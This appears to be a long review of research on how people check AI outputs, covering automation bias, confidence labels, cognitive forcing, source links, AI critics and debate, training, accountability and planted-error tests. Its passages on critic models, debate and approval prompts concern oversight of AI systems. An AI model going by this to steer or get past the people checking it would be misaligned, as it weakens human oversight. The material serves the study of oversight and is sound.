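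People who make such decisions for a living might behave differently. *What is Human in Judgment* (2026) found that people from the US Military Academy had a better-calibrated view of AI than the general public and were less susceptible to automation bias. The paper describes its results as the first direct experimental evidence on automation bias in a military population. Training in decision-making may explain the difference, but people who enter a military academy differ from the public in many other ways.

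An organisation's practices can also reflect beliefs about a system. Horowitz and Kahn describe two accidents in 2003 where failures in the Patriot missile system's automated tracking and identification contributed to three deaths. An automated aid made the initial error, and established practice was to default to the automated settings. An operator's trust in a system may matter less when the organisation has already decided what the operator should normally do.

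Reviews link missed errors more firmly to low error rates and competing tasks than to any personal characteristic of the checker. In *Human-AI Collaboration in Healthcare*, Strong, Rogers and colleagues (2026) reviewed 140 studies, of which 57 measured trust explicitly. Of those 57, 41 relied mainly on people's own reports, and few studies in the review used outcomes based on calibration. Such research can show that some people trust AI more than others, but it seldom shows whether those people are more likely to approve its mistakes.

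### Rejecting sound outputs

Distrust leads to errors too. Horowitz and Kahn define algorithm aversion as rejecting an algorithm's advice in favour of one's own judgement despite evidence that the algorithm should be relied on. They cite research in which people trusted a system less after seeing it fail, even when it was normally very reliable. Choudhury and colleagues describe experiments by Rittenberg and others in which trust sometimes fell while reliability was improving, and was hard to rebuild after people had experienced a poor system. For the dermatologists, a general reluctance to take advice protects against the AI's mistakes but leaves some of their own uncorrected.

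Lijo finds that overrating a system does more harm than underrating it, but this doesn't settle which error is worse, because the model assumes that extra suspicion only takes more time and never leads a checker to reject a sound output. Real checkers do reject sound outputs, and rejecting a correct diagnosis can harm a patient as much as accepting a wrong one.

*What is Human in Judgment* concludes that reducing automation bias does not automatically reduce algorithm aversion, and that each may need its own remedy. Signal detection theory helps explain why. Better sensitivity can reduce wrong approvals and needless rejections at once, whereas a change in threshold reduces one but increases the other. Suppose a warning made Choudhury's participants more suspicious but no better at spotting mistakes, and their acceptance of wrong recommendations fell from 50% to 20%. They would then reject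 about 45% of correct recommendations instead of 16.5%. With a system that is right 95% of the time, the warning would prevent 15 wrong approvals per 1,000 outputs but add about 268 needless rejections. That is worthwhile only if a wrong approval is at least 18 times as bad as a needless rejection.

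## Which displays and procedures help checkers doubt the right outputs?

A useful display or procedure makes checkers doubt flawed outputs more than sound ones, rather than making them more suspicious of everything. To test for this, researchers have to measure how often people accept right outputs, how often they accept wrong ones, and how confident they are in each verdict. Most experiments on displays and procedures measure both acceptance rates, but only some measure confidence, and hardly any report it separately for wrong approvals.

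### Showing the system's own confidence

If a system displays how sure it is of each output, the checker can concentrate on the least certain ones. Fregosi and colleagues tested this in their experiment with 184 people and 20 logic puzzles. Participants chose one of five answers to each puzzle and rated their confidence. They then saw advice that seemed to come from an AI, labelled as high, medium or low confidence, and could change both their answer and their rating. The researchers had scripted the advice so that half of it was right. People in a pilot study had solved only about 26% of such puzzles alone.

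The researchers called a label "calibrated" if it expressed high confidence in right advice or low confidence in wrong advice. Eight puzzles had calibrated labels, seven had miscalibrated ones and five had medium ones. After participants saw the advice, their accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles with calibrated labels and by 2 points on those with miscalibrated labels.

A system's scores, like a checker's own confidence, can be calibrated overall without separating right outputs from wrong ones. The labels that helped in this experiment were high whenever the advice was right and low whenever it was wrong. Real systems can't separate the two this reliably, so the 20 points are closer to the most that labels could achieve on these puzzles than to what a real system's scores would achieve.

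Participants were more likely to follow advice labeled high confidence, whether it was right or wrong. Those who had started with the right answer gave it up for wrong advice about a third of the time when the advice was labeled high confidence, and about one time in seven when it was labeled low confidence. Most of those who had started with a wrong answer switched to the right advice when it was labeled high confidence, but most kept their wrong answer when it was labeled low confidence. Misleading labels therefore led people to accept more wrong advice and less right advice.

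Everyone saw the same puzzles in the same order with the same labels, so some of these differences may come from the puzzles. Wrong advice with a medium label misled people even less often than wrong advice with a low label, which is hard to explain by the labels alone. Fregosi and colleagues used participants' own confidence ratings only as part of a combined score for appropriate reliance, so the experiment doesn't show how sure people felt when they followed wrong advice.

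A low score doesn't always make people doubtful enough, either, as with the pathologists who followed wrong low-confidence predictions about slides of the larynx.

A designer can also use the score without showing it to the checker. In *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) studied people verifying facts in AI outputs. Combining human and AI verdicts according to the AI's confidence gave better results than using either alone. But when the researchers showed people the AI's verdict, explanation and confidence, people relied too much on the AI. The confidence score may not have caused this, since people saw all three together. Still, the results suggest using the score to decide which outputs need a human verdict, and not showing it to the person who gives that verdict.

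### Deciding before seeing the advice

Cognitive forcing procedures make people think before they accept advice. They come from medicine and aviation, where checklists and "diagnostic time-outs" serve this purpose. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, applied them to AI advice in an online experiment with 199 people. Participants picked the ingredient with the most carbohydrate in a photographed meal, then chose a replacement with less carbohydrate and a similar flavour. A simulated AI identified the right ingredient in 75% of the meals.

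Some participants saw the AI's suggestion and an explanation immediately. Others went through one of three forcing procedures: they had to click to see the suggestion, wait 30 seconds for it, or commit to their own answer first. The results for picking the ingredient were:

| | No AI | Advice shown at once | Advice with forcing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Followed the AI when it was wrong | – | 64% | 48% |
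| Picked correctly when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| Picked correctly across all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |

Forcing reduced the harm from wrong advice, but people without AI still did much better on the meals where the AI was wrong. Forcing may also have slightly lowered accuracy when the AI was right. The AI was wrong on a quarter of the meals, so these averages imply that accuracy on the rest was about 72% with immediate advice and 67% with forcing. This estimate is rough, but the loss seems acceptable given the gain on the meals where the AI was wrong.

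The three forcing procedures did not differ reliably from one another, so the experiment doesn't show that deciding first works better than waiting. Acceptance of wrong advice fell from 64% to 48%, but the effect on false assurance is unknown because Buçinca and colleagues asked participants how much they trusted the AI, not how sure they were of their answers.

In *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026) gave the decide-first procedure a harder test by using an AI that got steadily worse. They describe their 48 participants as physicians, although 18 were final-year medical students and 19 were residents. Each participant classified 40 recorded heart sounds as normal or abnormal with the AI's help. The researchers told participants that the AI had been 96% accurate in earlier tests, but they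 had set its recommendations to be right for 90% of the first block of ten sounds, 60% of the second, 50% of the third and none of the fourth. In the last block, they also paired each sound with a picture of a different recording, as a further clue that something was wrong.

Half of the participants saw the AI's recommendation before they heard the sound. The other half listened first, gave a verdict and a confidence rating, and could revise both after seeing the recommendation. Everyone rated their confidence in each verdict from 1 ("I am guessing") to 5 ("Absolutely confident"), and rated their trust in the system after every fifth sound.

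Average accuracy fell from 81% in the first block to 58% in the last. In the first block, participants did worse than the AI alone. In the later blocks, they did better than the AI but worse than the decide-first group had done before seeing the AI's advice.

Deciding before seeing the recommendation did not help. In the last block, where every recommendation was wrong, the group that decided first scored 52%, against 65% for the group that saw the recommendation first. There were only two possible answers, so the groups must have accepted 48% and 35% of the recommendations, respectively.

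The decide-first group's initial verdicts did not become reliably less accurate during the session. These participants could still classify the sounds, but they changed correct verdicts to wrong ones after seeing the advice. The 12-point gap between the groups is less certain, because each group had only 24 people, their scores varied widely, and the result contradicted the researchers' prediction. The safer conclusion is that deciding first did not help here.

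Only six of the 48 participants (12.5%) mentioned unprompted that the AI had become less reliable, and only 18 did when asked directly whether the system had changed. The decide-first group noticed the decline no more often than the other group, even though the procedure gave them evidence of it. The AI was always wrong in the last block, so anyone whose own verdicts were mostly right disagreed with it most of the time.

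Schlicker and colleagues report that, in the decide-first group, people's confidence in their initial verdicts was reliably lower by the third block, while their trust in the AI was reliably lower only by the fourth. Participants therefore seem to have doubted themselves before they doubted the AI, even though the AI was failing. The researchers suggest that the advertised 96% accuracy led people to blame their own judgement when they disagreed with the AI.

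They call this interpretation tentative. Another reason for caution is that a fall in trust was harder to detect than a fall in confidence, because participants gave ten confidence ratings per block but only two trust ratings, and their trust varied more from person to person. Over the whole session, final confidence fell from 3.39 to 3.04 and trust from 3.40 to 3.03, nearly the same amount on their five-point scales.

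A drop of 0.35 points in confidence is small beside a drop of 23 percentage points in accuracy. But an average confidence of 3.04 means "somewhat confident", so many of the wrong approvals in the last block probably came from people who weren't certain, though the published results don't give confidence for those approvals alone. The results do show that people can doubt the wrong thing, because the decide-first group became less sure of their initial verdicts even though those verdicts were about as accurate as before. This loss of confidence may have made it easier for the AI to change their minds.

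The test was somewhat artificial, since participants had no patient to examine and few real systems decline steadily to 0%. But other attempts at forcing have also had disappointing results. *AI Watchdog* (2026) describes a 373-person experiment on the risk of violence by psychiatric patients, in which three forcing procedures failed to reduce the influence of biased AI recommendations.

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested cognitive forcing on longer outputs in *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*. They had 214 people review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained deliberate errors. Before giving a verdict, one group had to identify the assumptions behind each step of the plan, another had to say what would happen if a step changed, a third had to do both, and a control group did neither.

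People who looked for assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, and those who answered "what if" questions accepted the most. The difference between these groups was reliable, but neither group differed reliably from the control group. The paper's abstract says that the questions about assumptions "most effectively reduced overreliance", which is more than this result supports.

In another statistical model in the paper, by contrast, the assumptions group was less accurate than the control group. That model also showed people doing better on flawed drafts than on sound ones, the opposite of the raw results, so the analysis may have counted wrong answers as right. Participants found the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted the most flawed drafts. This is a good reason not to choose a procedure by asking users which one helps.

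### Making errors cheap to find

Forcing adds to the checker's work. Another approach is to reduce the work of finding a flaw. In Lijo's model of when to stop checking, a well-informed person who stops at the best moment misses this share of the flaws:

share missed = T ÷ [p × (L − R)]

Here T is the average time needed to find a flaw, p the error rate, L the harm from a missed flaw and R the work of repairing a flaw. With the earlier figures of 600 minutes for L and 10 for R, and an error rate of 2%, the checker misses 42% of flaws if finding one takes five minutes on average. If a better display cuts that average to one minute, the checker misses 8% and spends 2.5 minutes on each output instead of 4.3.

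*Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* (Vasconcelos et al., 2022) tested this idea with mazes. Participants had to find the real exit among four, with suggestions from an AI that was right 80% of the time. Some participants also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the route went through a wall, so these participants could find the error by tracing the route.

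The drawn route reduced acceptance of wrong exits only on the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide. People could solve the smaller mazes themselves without much trouble, so the route saved them little work. Participants given the route as a list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted wrong exits about as often as those given no explanation, presumably because following the list was nearly as hard as solving the maze.

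On the largest mazes, the drawn route also raised overall accuracy. Most of the AI's suggestions were right, so people can't have achieved this by rejecting more suggestions regardless of whether they were right. In another of the experiments, people accepted fewer wrong exits when a correct answer earned them 50 cents instead of 1 cent, which also fits the theory that people weigh the effort of checking against its benefit.

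In the most extreme version, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this accepted a wrong exit, but that is too few people for a precise estimate. A more basic limit is that software that can mark where a route breaks the rules could reject the answer without asking anyone. Displays of this kind are most useful for errors that a person can recognise but the software can't.

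Every wrong answer in these mazes came with a visibly flawed explanation, which isn't true of a language model's wrong answers. Vasconcelos and colleagues asked about trust in the AI but did not measure confidence in each answer, so their results cover wrong approvals without showing which ones were confident.

### Sources and contradictions

Links to sources are a common attempt to make a language model's answers easier to check. Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025), in *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, tested them with 308 people, who answered difficult factual questions with the help of a fictional model called Theta. The researchers varied whether Theta's answer was right, whether an explanation came with it, and whether it had clickable sources. Participants also rated their confidence in each final answer from 1 to 7:

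| Participants saw | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong | Confidence when Theta was right | Confidence when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The answer only | 67.2% | 78.2% | 4.55 | 4.92 |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% | 5.26 | 5.47 |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% | 5.50 | 5.43 |
| Both | 79.9% | 76.9% | 5.83 | 5.61 |

Most people in a pilot study had got each of the questions wrong, which is why participants who saw only the answer agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones. Explanations raised agreement with both right and wrong answers. Sources raised agreement with right answers by 6 points and lowered agreement with wrong ones by 10, so by this measure they helped participants tell right answers from wrong ones.

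However, sources raised people's confidence ratings for their final answers by about half a point, even when Theta was wrong. Some of these people had rejected Theta's answer and may have felt sure because a source supported their decision. But more than two thirds had accepted it, so sources may have reduced the number of wrong approvals while making people more confident in those that remained. Kim and colleagues could settle this by reporting confidence separately for people who accepted a wrong answer and people who rejected it.

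Sources did slightly improve people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones. When people saw only the answer, their confidence was on average 0.37 points lower when Theta was right than when it was wrong. With sources, it was 0.07 points higher when Theta was right. With both sources and explanations, that difference grew to 0.22 points, but people also accepted more of the wrong answers than they did with sources alone.

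Of the 308 participants, 189 never clicked on a source in the four questions that offered them. When Theta was wrong, people who clicked gave the right answer only 37.0% of the time, though this was more often than the 24.2% for those who had sources but didn't click. The people who clicked may have been more careful to begin with. Some participants said that just seeing links made an answer more credible, which could falsely reassure anyone who doesn't follow them.

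Contradictions in an explanation gave readers a reason for doubt that they could notice without consulting another source. For example, Theta answered yes when asked whether more than two thirds of South America's people live in Brazil, but then gave populations of about 213 million for Brazil and 430 million for the continent, which is about half. Participants agreed with 69.7% of wrong answers whose explanations contradicted themselves, and with 83.3% of wrong answers whose explanations were consistent.

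Only three questions had contradictory explanations, and the researchers did not assign contradictions at random, so those questions may have differed in other ways. In this experiment, a contradiction in the explanation always meant the answer was wrong, but most people who saw one still accepted the answer. Kim and colleagues suggest that software should highlight such contradictions.

A more radical option is to show the evidence and leave out the AI's verdict. When Jain and colleagues gave their fact-checkers only search results and evidence, people trusted the assistance more appropriately than when they also saw the AI's conclusion. *Mitigating the impact of biased artificial intelligence in emergency decision-making* describes a similar result with 438 clinicians and 516 non-experts, who chose between medical help and the police in mental health emergencies. A biased AI's recommendations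 led both groups to choose the police more often for African-American and Muslim men. When the AI gave descriptive flags instead of recommendations, their decisions stayed as unbiased as without it.

This could mean that people used the flags sensibly or that they ignored them. Participants were unbiased without AI, so the AI had no bias to correct. To judge whether flags are better than recommendations overall, researchers would also need to know how much less people benefit from good advice when it comes as a flag.

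### Marking the parts most likely to be wrong

If software can identify the doubtful parts of a program, highlighting them might show a reviewer which lines to read closely, which a score for the whole program can't do. *Generation Probabilities Are Not Enough* (2023) describes an experiment in which 30 employees of a large technology company corrected code from Codex, an early OpenAI model. Each did one task without highlights, one with highlights on the pieces of code to which Codex had given a low probability, and one with highlights on the pieces that programmers were most likely to change, judging by the edits of earlier participants.

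| | No highlights | Low-probability code | Code likely to need edits |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average time, with a limit of 10 minutes | 9.3 minutes | 9.6 minutes | 8.6 minutes |
| Tests passed | 38.3% | 30.0% | 50.0% |
| Highlighted code left unchanged | – | 73.9% | 35.3% |
| Other code left unchanged | 79.3% | 80.9% | 87.1% |

Highlights based on probability did not help, because a model can be unsure which word comes next when several would be equally correct. These highlights often marked harmless choices, such as the start of a new function, and missed obvious errors. One participant called them noise and ignored them. Highlights based on likely edits were more accurate, and people worked faster with them than with the probability highlights, but the differences in tests passed could be due to chance.

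Highlights could also give false assurance about whatever they leave unmarked, much as radiologists are reassured when an AI flags nothing, but they don't seem to have made people neglect the unmarked code here. The last row of the table shows that people left 87.1% of the unmarked code alone when they had the edit-based highlights, against 79.3% of all code when they had none. The 79.3% includes the troublesome parts that the highlights would have marked, and the paper's other figures imply that it would also be about 87% without those parts.

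One task still illustrates the danger. Codex's program for writing numbers in base 7 contained a stray "0", which the edit-based highlights marked. Deleting it made the program pass every test, but the program still failed in one unusual case the tests didn't cover. Three of the nine people with this highlight submitted the incomplete fix, as did two of the eleven without highlights. This is no real difference, though those with the highlight submitted it slightly sooner. The researchers didn't ask how sure people were that their code was right.

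Newer designs mark risk at a larger scale. In *Trust-Calibrated Code Review*, Heander, Sergeyuk and colleagues (2026) worked with developers and the software company JetBrains on a tool for reviewing AI-written changes that affect many files. It marks the risk of each file and line, and includes an AI "judge". Of 43 practitioners who watched an animated demonstration, 63% expected the tool to reduce their reviewing effort, which would be an improvement only if it marks the right places. About a third of them had taken part in earlier workshops for the project, and nobody tested whether reviewers found more faults.

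### A second AI as critic

A second AI can look for flaws in the first one's output and point them out to the checker. For *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) inserted 100 errors into ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several language models and two commercial reviewing tools. The best system found 71 errors and the worst found 30. Together they found 93. The seven that every system missed were omissions, where Litvak had deleted information from a paper instead of adding a mistake. Litvak did not measure false alarms, so the results don't show how much time a reader would waste on objections to sound work.

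A checker can use these figures to estimate how likely an output is to be flawed when the critic finds nothing. Suppose that 20% of outputs contain one serious error, and that a critic finds 71% of such errors and never raises a false alarm. When it finds nothing, the chance of an error falls from 20% to about 7%, which is a large improvement but not proof that the output is correct. If the flaw is an omission that the critic can't detect, its finding nothing is no evidence that the output is complete.

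Checkers also have to notice when the critic is wrong. In *EduPanel* (2026), experts checked an AI judge's assessments of teaching videos, some of which contained planted errors. The experts disagreed with 44% of the planted errors and 10% of the correct assessments, so they had some ability to tell the two apart. But they revised their own ratings about as often after a wrong assessment (21%) as after a right one (17%), so noticing a doubtful assessment is evidently a separate step from acting on that doubt.

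The best evidence on confidence comes from Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026), in *Confirmation Bias*. They had 106 freelancers without expertise judge GPT-4's answers to 48 questions on contract law, evidence law, surgery and the invented language Lojban. The model was right 75% of the time, and the researchers told participants it was usually but not always right. For each question, participants estimated the likelihood of each of two answers three times, first before seeing the model's answer, then after reading it, and finally after about 20 minutes of online research. Half also received a list of points to investigate, which GPT-4 had written to help people evaluate its answer.

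The guidance did not help. Participants who received it got 73% of the questions right, and those who didn't got 74%. Someone who accepted every one of the model's answers would have scored 75%. In an exploratory analysis, people with the guidance moved less far towards the model's right answers than people without it, but just as far towards its wrong ones, which is the opposite of what a good remedy would do.

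Doing research made participants more confident in the model's answers on average, even when those answers were wrong. Their confidence rose more when the model was right, so the research had some value. Several participants explained that they had found nothing to contradict the model. One wrote that "the only conclusion I could come to was that AI was correct", and considered answering that they were 100% sure.

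Finding nothing should have made them only slightly more confident. Suppose that 20 minutes of research exposes a wrong answer 30% of the time and never casts doubt on a right one. Someone who starts out 75% sure that an answer is right and finds no contradiction should then be about 81% sure. Experts who reviewed the guidance for the model's wrong answers thought only 39% of the suggested questions were likely to lead a non-expert towards the truth, so a fruitless search was often weak evidence that the answer was right.

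This experiment measured confidence in particular answers before participants knew the outcome, so it comes closer than most to measuring false assurance. It doesn't show that the guidance caused the extra confidence, because confidence in wrong answers rose in both groups. GPT-4 wrote both the answers and the guidance, so the experiment tested a model helping people check its own work, not an independent critic. A different model might make different mistakes, as Litvak's systems partly did.

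Checkers may also defer to a persuasive critic instead of judging the output themselves. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that this could cancel out the benefit of involving a person. Giving several checkers the same critique could also make their verdicts less independent. In a trial in *Peer review should constrain evaluative authority* (2026), four people rated a research paper after reading the same AI critique and gave it 5, 5, 5 and 6. The paper's original reviewers had given it 3, 6, 6 and 8. Four people are far too few to establish the effect, but it would matter to a hospital or software team that relies on several reviewers to catch different mistakes.

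Debate is an attempt to prevent such deference. Two models argue for opposite answers, and a person decides between them. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (2026) summarises earlier experiments in which judges were more accurate after a debate than after talking to a single AI adviser. But that adviser had to argue for the wrong answer half the time. A real assistant usually recommends the answer it considers right, so it is much harder to do better than people who simply defer to it. Recchia and colleagues knew of no published test with human judges in which debate or a similar method beat a leading model that chose its own side.

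Their own preliminary experiment didn't provide one either. In it, 192 people answered difficult questions after chatting with an older model that was right 75% of the time. Those who only chatted with it got 69% right, and those who also saw its arguments for both answers got 73%.

*Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) reports that human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% before a debate to 57.6% after it, with larger gains among judges who started out less confident. After the debate, their high-confidence verdicts were also more reliable than their other verdicts, and checkers need their confidence to track accuracy in this way. But these results compare the same judges before and after the debate, so they don't show that a debate works better than a single adviser. The judges also still got more than 40% of the questions wrong after the debate.

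## Do training, accountability and planted errors keep checkers alert?

Besides improving its displays, an organisation can try to reduce wrong approvals by training its checkers, holding them to account, testing them with planted errors, or changing which outputs reach them. In experiments, some of these measures reduce one kind of error but not another. Most of the experiments counted wrong approvals or missed problems without reporting how sure people felt about their decisions.

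### Warnings and practice

Training can be as simple as a warning. In Skitka's two-person crew experiment, one group of students learned that they could check the flight aid's instructions, and a second group learned that they must. A third group also learned about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. On average, the groups followed 3.84, 3.31 and 2.59 of the six wrong instructions, respectively. Only the third group did reliably better, so an order to verify had little effect unless the students also knew which mistakes to expect.

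None of the training reduced omission errors. A trained person can check a wrong instruction, but nothing prompts them to look for an event the automation misses. Even the third group followed 43% of the wrong instructions, which is consistent with the conclusion of *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* that training and instructions can't prevent automation bias.

Warnings had a larger effect in a simpler task. Vicente and Matute (2026), in *Warning people about the risk of AI error mitigates human acquisition*, asked people to diagnose a fictional disease by judging whether a tissue sample had more dark cells or more light ones. A simulated AI gave advice on 60 samples and was always wrong about one type, which made up ten of the 60. Participants then classified more samples without the AI. Their error rates on the type that the AI got wrong were:

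| What participants learned about the AI | With the AI | Afterwards, without it |
|---|---|---|
| Experiment 1: nothing about its accuracy | 29% | 19% |
| Experiment 1: 80% of its advice is correct | 20% | 13% |
| Experiment 1: 20% of its advice is wrong | 13% | 7% |
| Experiment 2: nothing about errors | 30% | 28% |
| Experiment 2: AI can be biased and wrong | 17% | 14% |

Vicente and Matute conclude that stressing the risk of error works better than stressing accuracy. The averages are consistent with this, but the difference between the "80% correct" and "20% wrong" groups could easily be due to chance. There is stronger evidence that a warning is better than no warning.

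The warnings helped people recognise when the AI was wrong without making them noticeably worse on samples where it was right, probably because anyone who looked at the cells could see the answer. A warning can prompt checkers to look again at evidence they know how to read, but it can't make a faint tumour easier to see. Even on this easy task, people in a third experiment who had both the AI and a warning made more errors than people who worked alone.

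Knowing how often a system fails is also not enough to stop people from following its wrong advice. In the first experiment, the group that learned nothing about the system's accuracy later estimated that 22% of the advice had been wrong, which was closer to the true figure of 17% than either informed group's estimate. Yet the uninformed group had followed the wrong advice most often.

Practice on actual failures can be more effective than a warning. In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey had engineering students run a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, named the fault and suggested a repair. The researchers warned all the students that the aid could fail. During training, half the students also experienced two faults that the aid failed to announce, and received feedback on whether they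 had caught them.

In the test that followed, the aid worked correctly for nine faults and then missed the tenth. Of the students who had only received the warning, 80% (about eight of ten) overlooked that fault, compared with 18% (two of eleven) of those who had practised. The groups were small, but the difference is too large to put down to chance. When the aid missed another fault shortly afterwards, 22% of the warned group and 18% of the practised group overlooked it, apparently because the warned group had learned from the first failure what the others had learned in training.

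The benefit did not carry over to a new kind of error. At the end of the test, the aid announced a fault but gave the wrong diagnosis, and 74% of the students ordered the wrong repair. Students who had practised on missed alarms did no better than the rest. In an earlier experiment described by Bahner and colleagues, students who had practised on wrong diagnoses later checked diagnoses more thoroughly, but didn't look at the system more often when no alarm was showing. Training therefore has to include each kind of failure that an organisation wants its checkers to catch.

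About a fifth of the students who ordered the wrong repair had first looked at every reading needed to prove the diagnosis wrong, so more training in checking the readings would not have helped them. They may have been wrongly confident, but the experiment recorded only their clicks and did not measure confidence.

It is unclear how long the effect of such training lasts, because Bahner and colleagues trained and tested the students on the same day. Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch (2012) found in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* that a system's failures influence people more strongly than its successes do, so some lasting benefit is plausible, but it could still fade over months of correct outputs.

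### Accountability

People who expect to explain a decision have a reason to check it. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reported in 2000 that students made fewer omission and commission errors when they were accountable for their overall performance or for the accuracy of their decisions. Both kinds of accountability give people a reason to get the answer right, but accountability for speed would not.

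Telling people they are responsible doesn't always work. When Mosier and colleagues made some professional pilots accountable in the simulator, their performance did not change significantly. Pilots who said they felt accountable double-checked the automation more, but they may have been more careful to begin with. BrainFacts' *Why AI Can Push You to Make the Wrong Decision at Work* describes research on hiring software in which reminding users that the final decision was theirs did not help either.

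Le and Kunz's *When humans stop thinking* reports the largest set of experiments, six with 1,370 participants in total, 160 of whom worked in retail. They use "complacency" more narrowly than usual, to mean intentionally neglecting to check an AI's output. In the first experiment, participants reviewed four AI-written social media posts for a clothing shop. Two contained errors, such as a claim that the shop was open around the clock. Some participants had to check thoroughly, justify their decisions and send the posts to a manager. Others only had to do a basic check, with no manager involved.

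Participants who felt less accountable had higher complacency scores. Each extra point of complacency multiplied the odds of accepting a wrong post by about 1.6 to 1.8, but did not reliably change the odds of accepting a correct one. Le and Kunz conclude that a lack of accountability is the main driver of complacency.

Their analysis doesn't establish this, because it compares people by how accountable they felt rather than by the instructions they received. Conscientious people may both feel more accountable and check more carefully, whatever their manager tells them. The overall link between accountability and wrong approvals also looks weak. Among the retail workers, feeling less accountable was associated with more acceptance of a wrong report through complacency (0.11 on the log-odds scale) but slightly less acceptance otherwise (−0.08, which could be due to chance), and the two nearly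 cancel out. The experiments measured what people accepted rather than how confident they were.

In one of the later experiments, the link between accountability and complacency was strongest when people handled a complicated refund procedure under a heavy workload. In another, complacent people were less prone to commission errors when they were accountable for results rather than for following the right process. A signed checklist may therefore not show that the signer checked the output.

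Accountability can also make people defer to the machine. In an experiment with chest X-rays, six radiologists decided whether each of the same 90 patients needed a follow-up scan. They did this four times, at least a month apart, first without AI and then with what they believed were AI results. The researchers had made 12 of these results wrong. In one session, they told the radiologists that the AI's results would not be saved. In the other two they said that the results would be kept, and in one of these the AI also drew a box around anything suspicious. The analysis left out one radiologist, who had doubted the cover story. The other five made these errors on the 12 cases:

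| | No AI | AI result deleted | AI result kept | AI result kept, with box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed a cancer that the AI called normal | 2.7% | 26.7% | 33.0% | 20.7% |
| Ordered a needless scan when the AI called a healthy patient abnormal | 51.4% | 80.5% | 86.0% | 80.5% |

Radiologists ordered fewer needless scans when they believed that the AI's result would be deleted. The difference was statistically significant but amounted to about two of 40 decisions. The difference in missed cancers could be due to chance. Both differences were small compared with the harm from the AI's wrong results. The radiologists rated their confidence in every decision, and their ratings barely changed from one session to another.

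A record may encourage deference by making it more embarrassing to wrongly overrule the AI than to wrongly agree with it. A doctor who wrongly overrules the AI leaves written proof that it was right, but can share the blame for a mistake they both made.

Suppose that the AI calls an X-ray abnormal, but the radiologist thinks there is only a 5% chance of cancer. Suppose also that a missed cancer is ten times as bad as a needless scan, which counts as 1:

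expected harm of ordering the scan = 0.95 × 1 = 0.95

expected harm of not ordering it = 0.05 × 10 = 0.5

The radiologist should overrule the AI. But if the record would make a missed cancer twice as bad for the radiologist personally, the second figure rises to 1.0 and ordering the scan becomes the safer choice for the radiologist. The radiologist then follows the AI despite being 95% sure that it is wrong. Training about automation bias would not prevent this approval, because the radiologist has no false confidence in the AI to correct.

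Deleting the AI's results is a poor solution, because investigators could not then find out why a patient came to harm. A hospital could instead record what the radiologist concluded before seeing the AI's result, and review cases where the radiologist wrongly agreed with the AI as seriously as cases where they wrongly overruled it.

### Planted errors

Checkers who rarely see a flaw get little practice, and their employer can't tell how many they miss. Airports address both problems with a method called threat image projection. While a security officer examines X-rays of real luggage, software occasionally inserts a stored picture of a weapon or bomb. The officer then gets a message that the image was a test, whether they reported it or let the bag through. Supervisors can add up each officer's results.

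The same method would work for AI outputs. Suppose that an organisation plants 100 flaws among the outputs that a checker reviews, and the checker catches 70:

estimated miss rate = 30 ÷ 100 = 30%

standard error = √(0.30 × 0.70 ÷ 100) ≈ 4.6 percentage points

95% confidence interval ≈ 30% ± 1.96 × 4.6 points, or 21% to 39%

Small tests give imprecise estimates of a checker's miss rate. A checker who misses three of ten planted flaws has an estimated miss rate of 30%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 11% to 60%. Narrowing that range to three percentage points either side of the estimate would take about 900 planted flaws, so a team may have to pool its results or collect them over a long period.

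The miss rate also gives an estimate of how many real flaws got through. If the checker caught 35 real flaws over the same period, and catches 70% of all flaws, there were about 35 ÷ 0.70 = 50 real flaws, and the checker missed about 15 of them. The number missed would be about 9 at a catch rate of 79% and about 22 at 61%.

Planted flaws could also measure false assurance if checkers rate their confidence before they learn whether an output was flawed. Suppose a checker approved 30 of 100 planted flaws and was at least 90% sure of 24 of those approvals. With 90% as the cut-off, the rate of false assurance would be 24% of all planted flaws, with a range of about 16% to 32%. Almost none of the studies of ordinary work can provide this figure, because nobody knows at the time of the check which outputs are flawed.

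All these estimates assume that planted flaws are as hard to find as real ones, but planted flaws may well be easier. People inventing errors tend to think of wrong numbers or missing lines, whereas a language model may misread the whole task in a plausible way. If the 35 real flaws the checker caught were only 40% of the total, about 52 got through, not the estimated 15. Organisations can reduce this problem by planting copies of real errors that they discovered late.

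Planted flaws also change how often checkers expect to find a flaw. If 1% of real outputs are flawed and the organisation plants flaws in another 4%, checkers encounter a flaw in about one output in 20 instead of one in 100. Research on rare targets suggests that they will then catch a larger share of the real flaws but also reject more sound outputs. The measured miss rate therefore applies only while the planting continues. Checkers may also learn to recognise the planted flaws, or start to assume that a strange output is probably a test.

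In the spacecraft experiments, practice on one kind of failure didn't help with a different kind, so an organisation that plants only wrong figures may train its checkers to find only wrong figures. Whoever runs the test must also make sure that a planted error never takes effect if a checker approves it, as Anthropic did with the dangerous commands it showed its testers.

### Asking less often

If people approve too readily because they have so much to approve, an obvious remedy is to request fewer approvals. In *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, Wang, Li and Tian (2026) examined 21 commercial and open-source agent systems and found that 15 prompt users to approve individual actions. They note that a single request to reorganise part of a program can lead to dozens of prompts.

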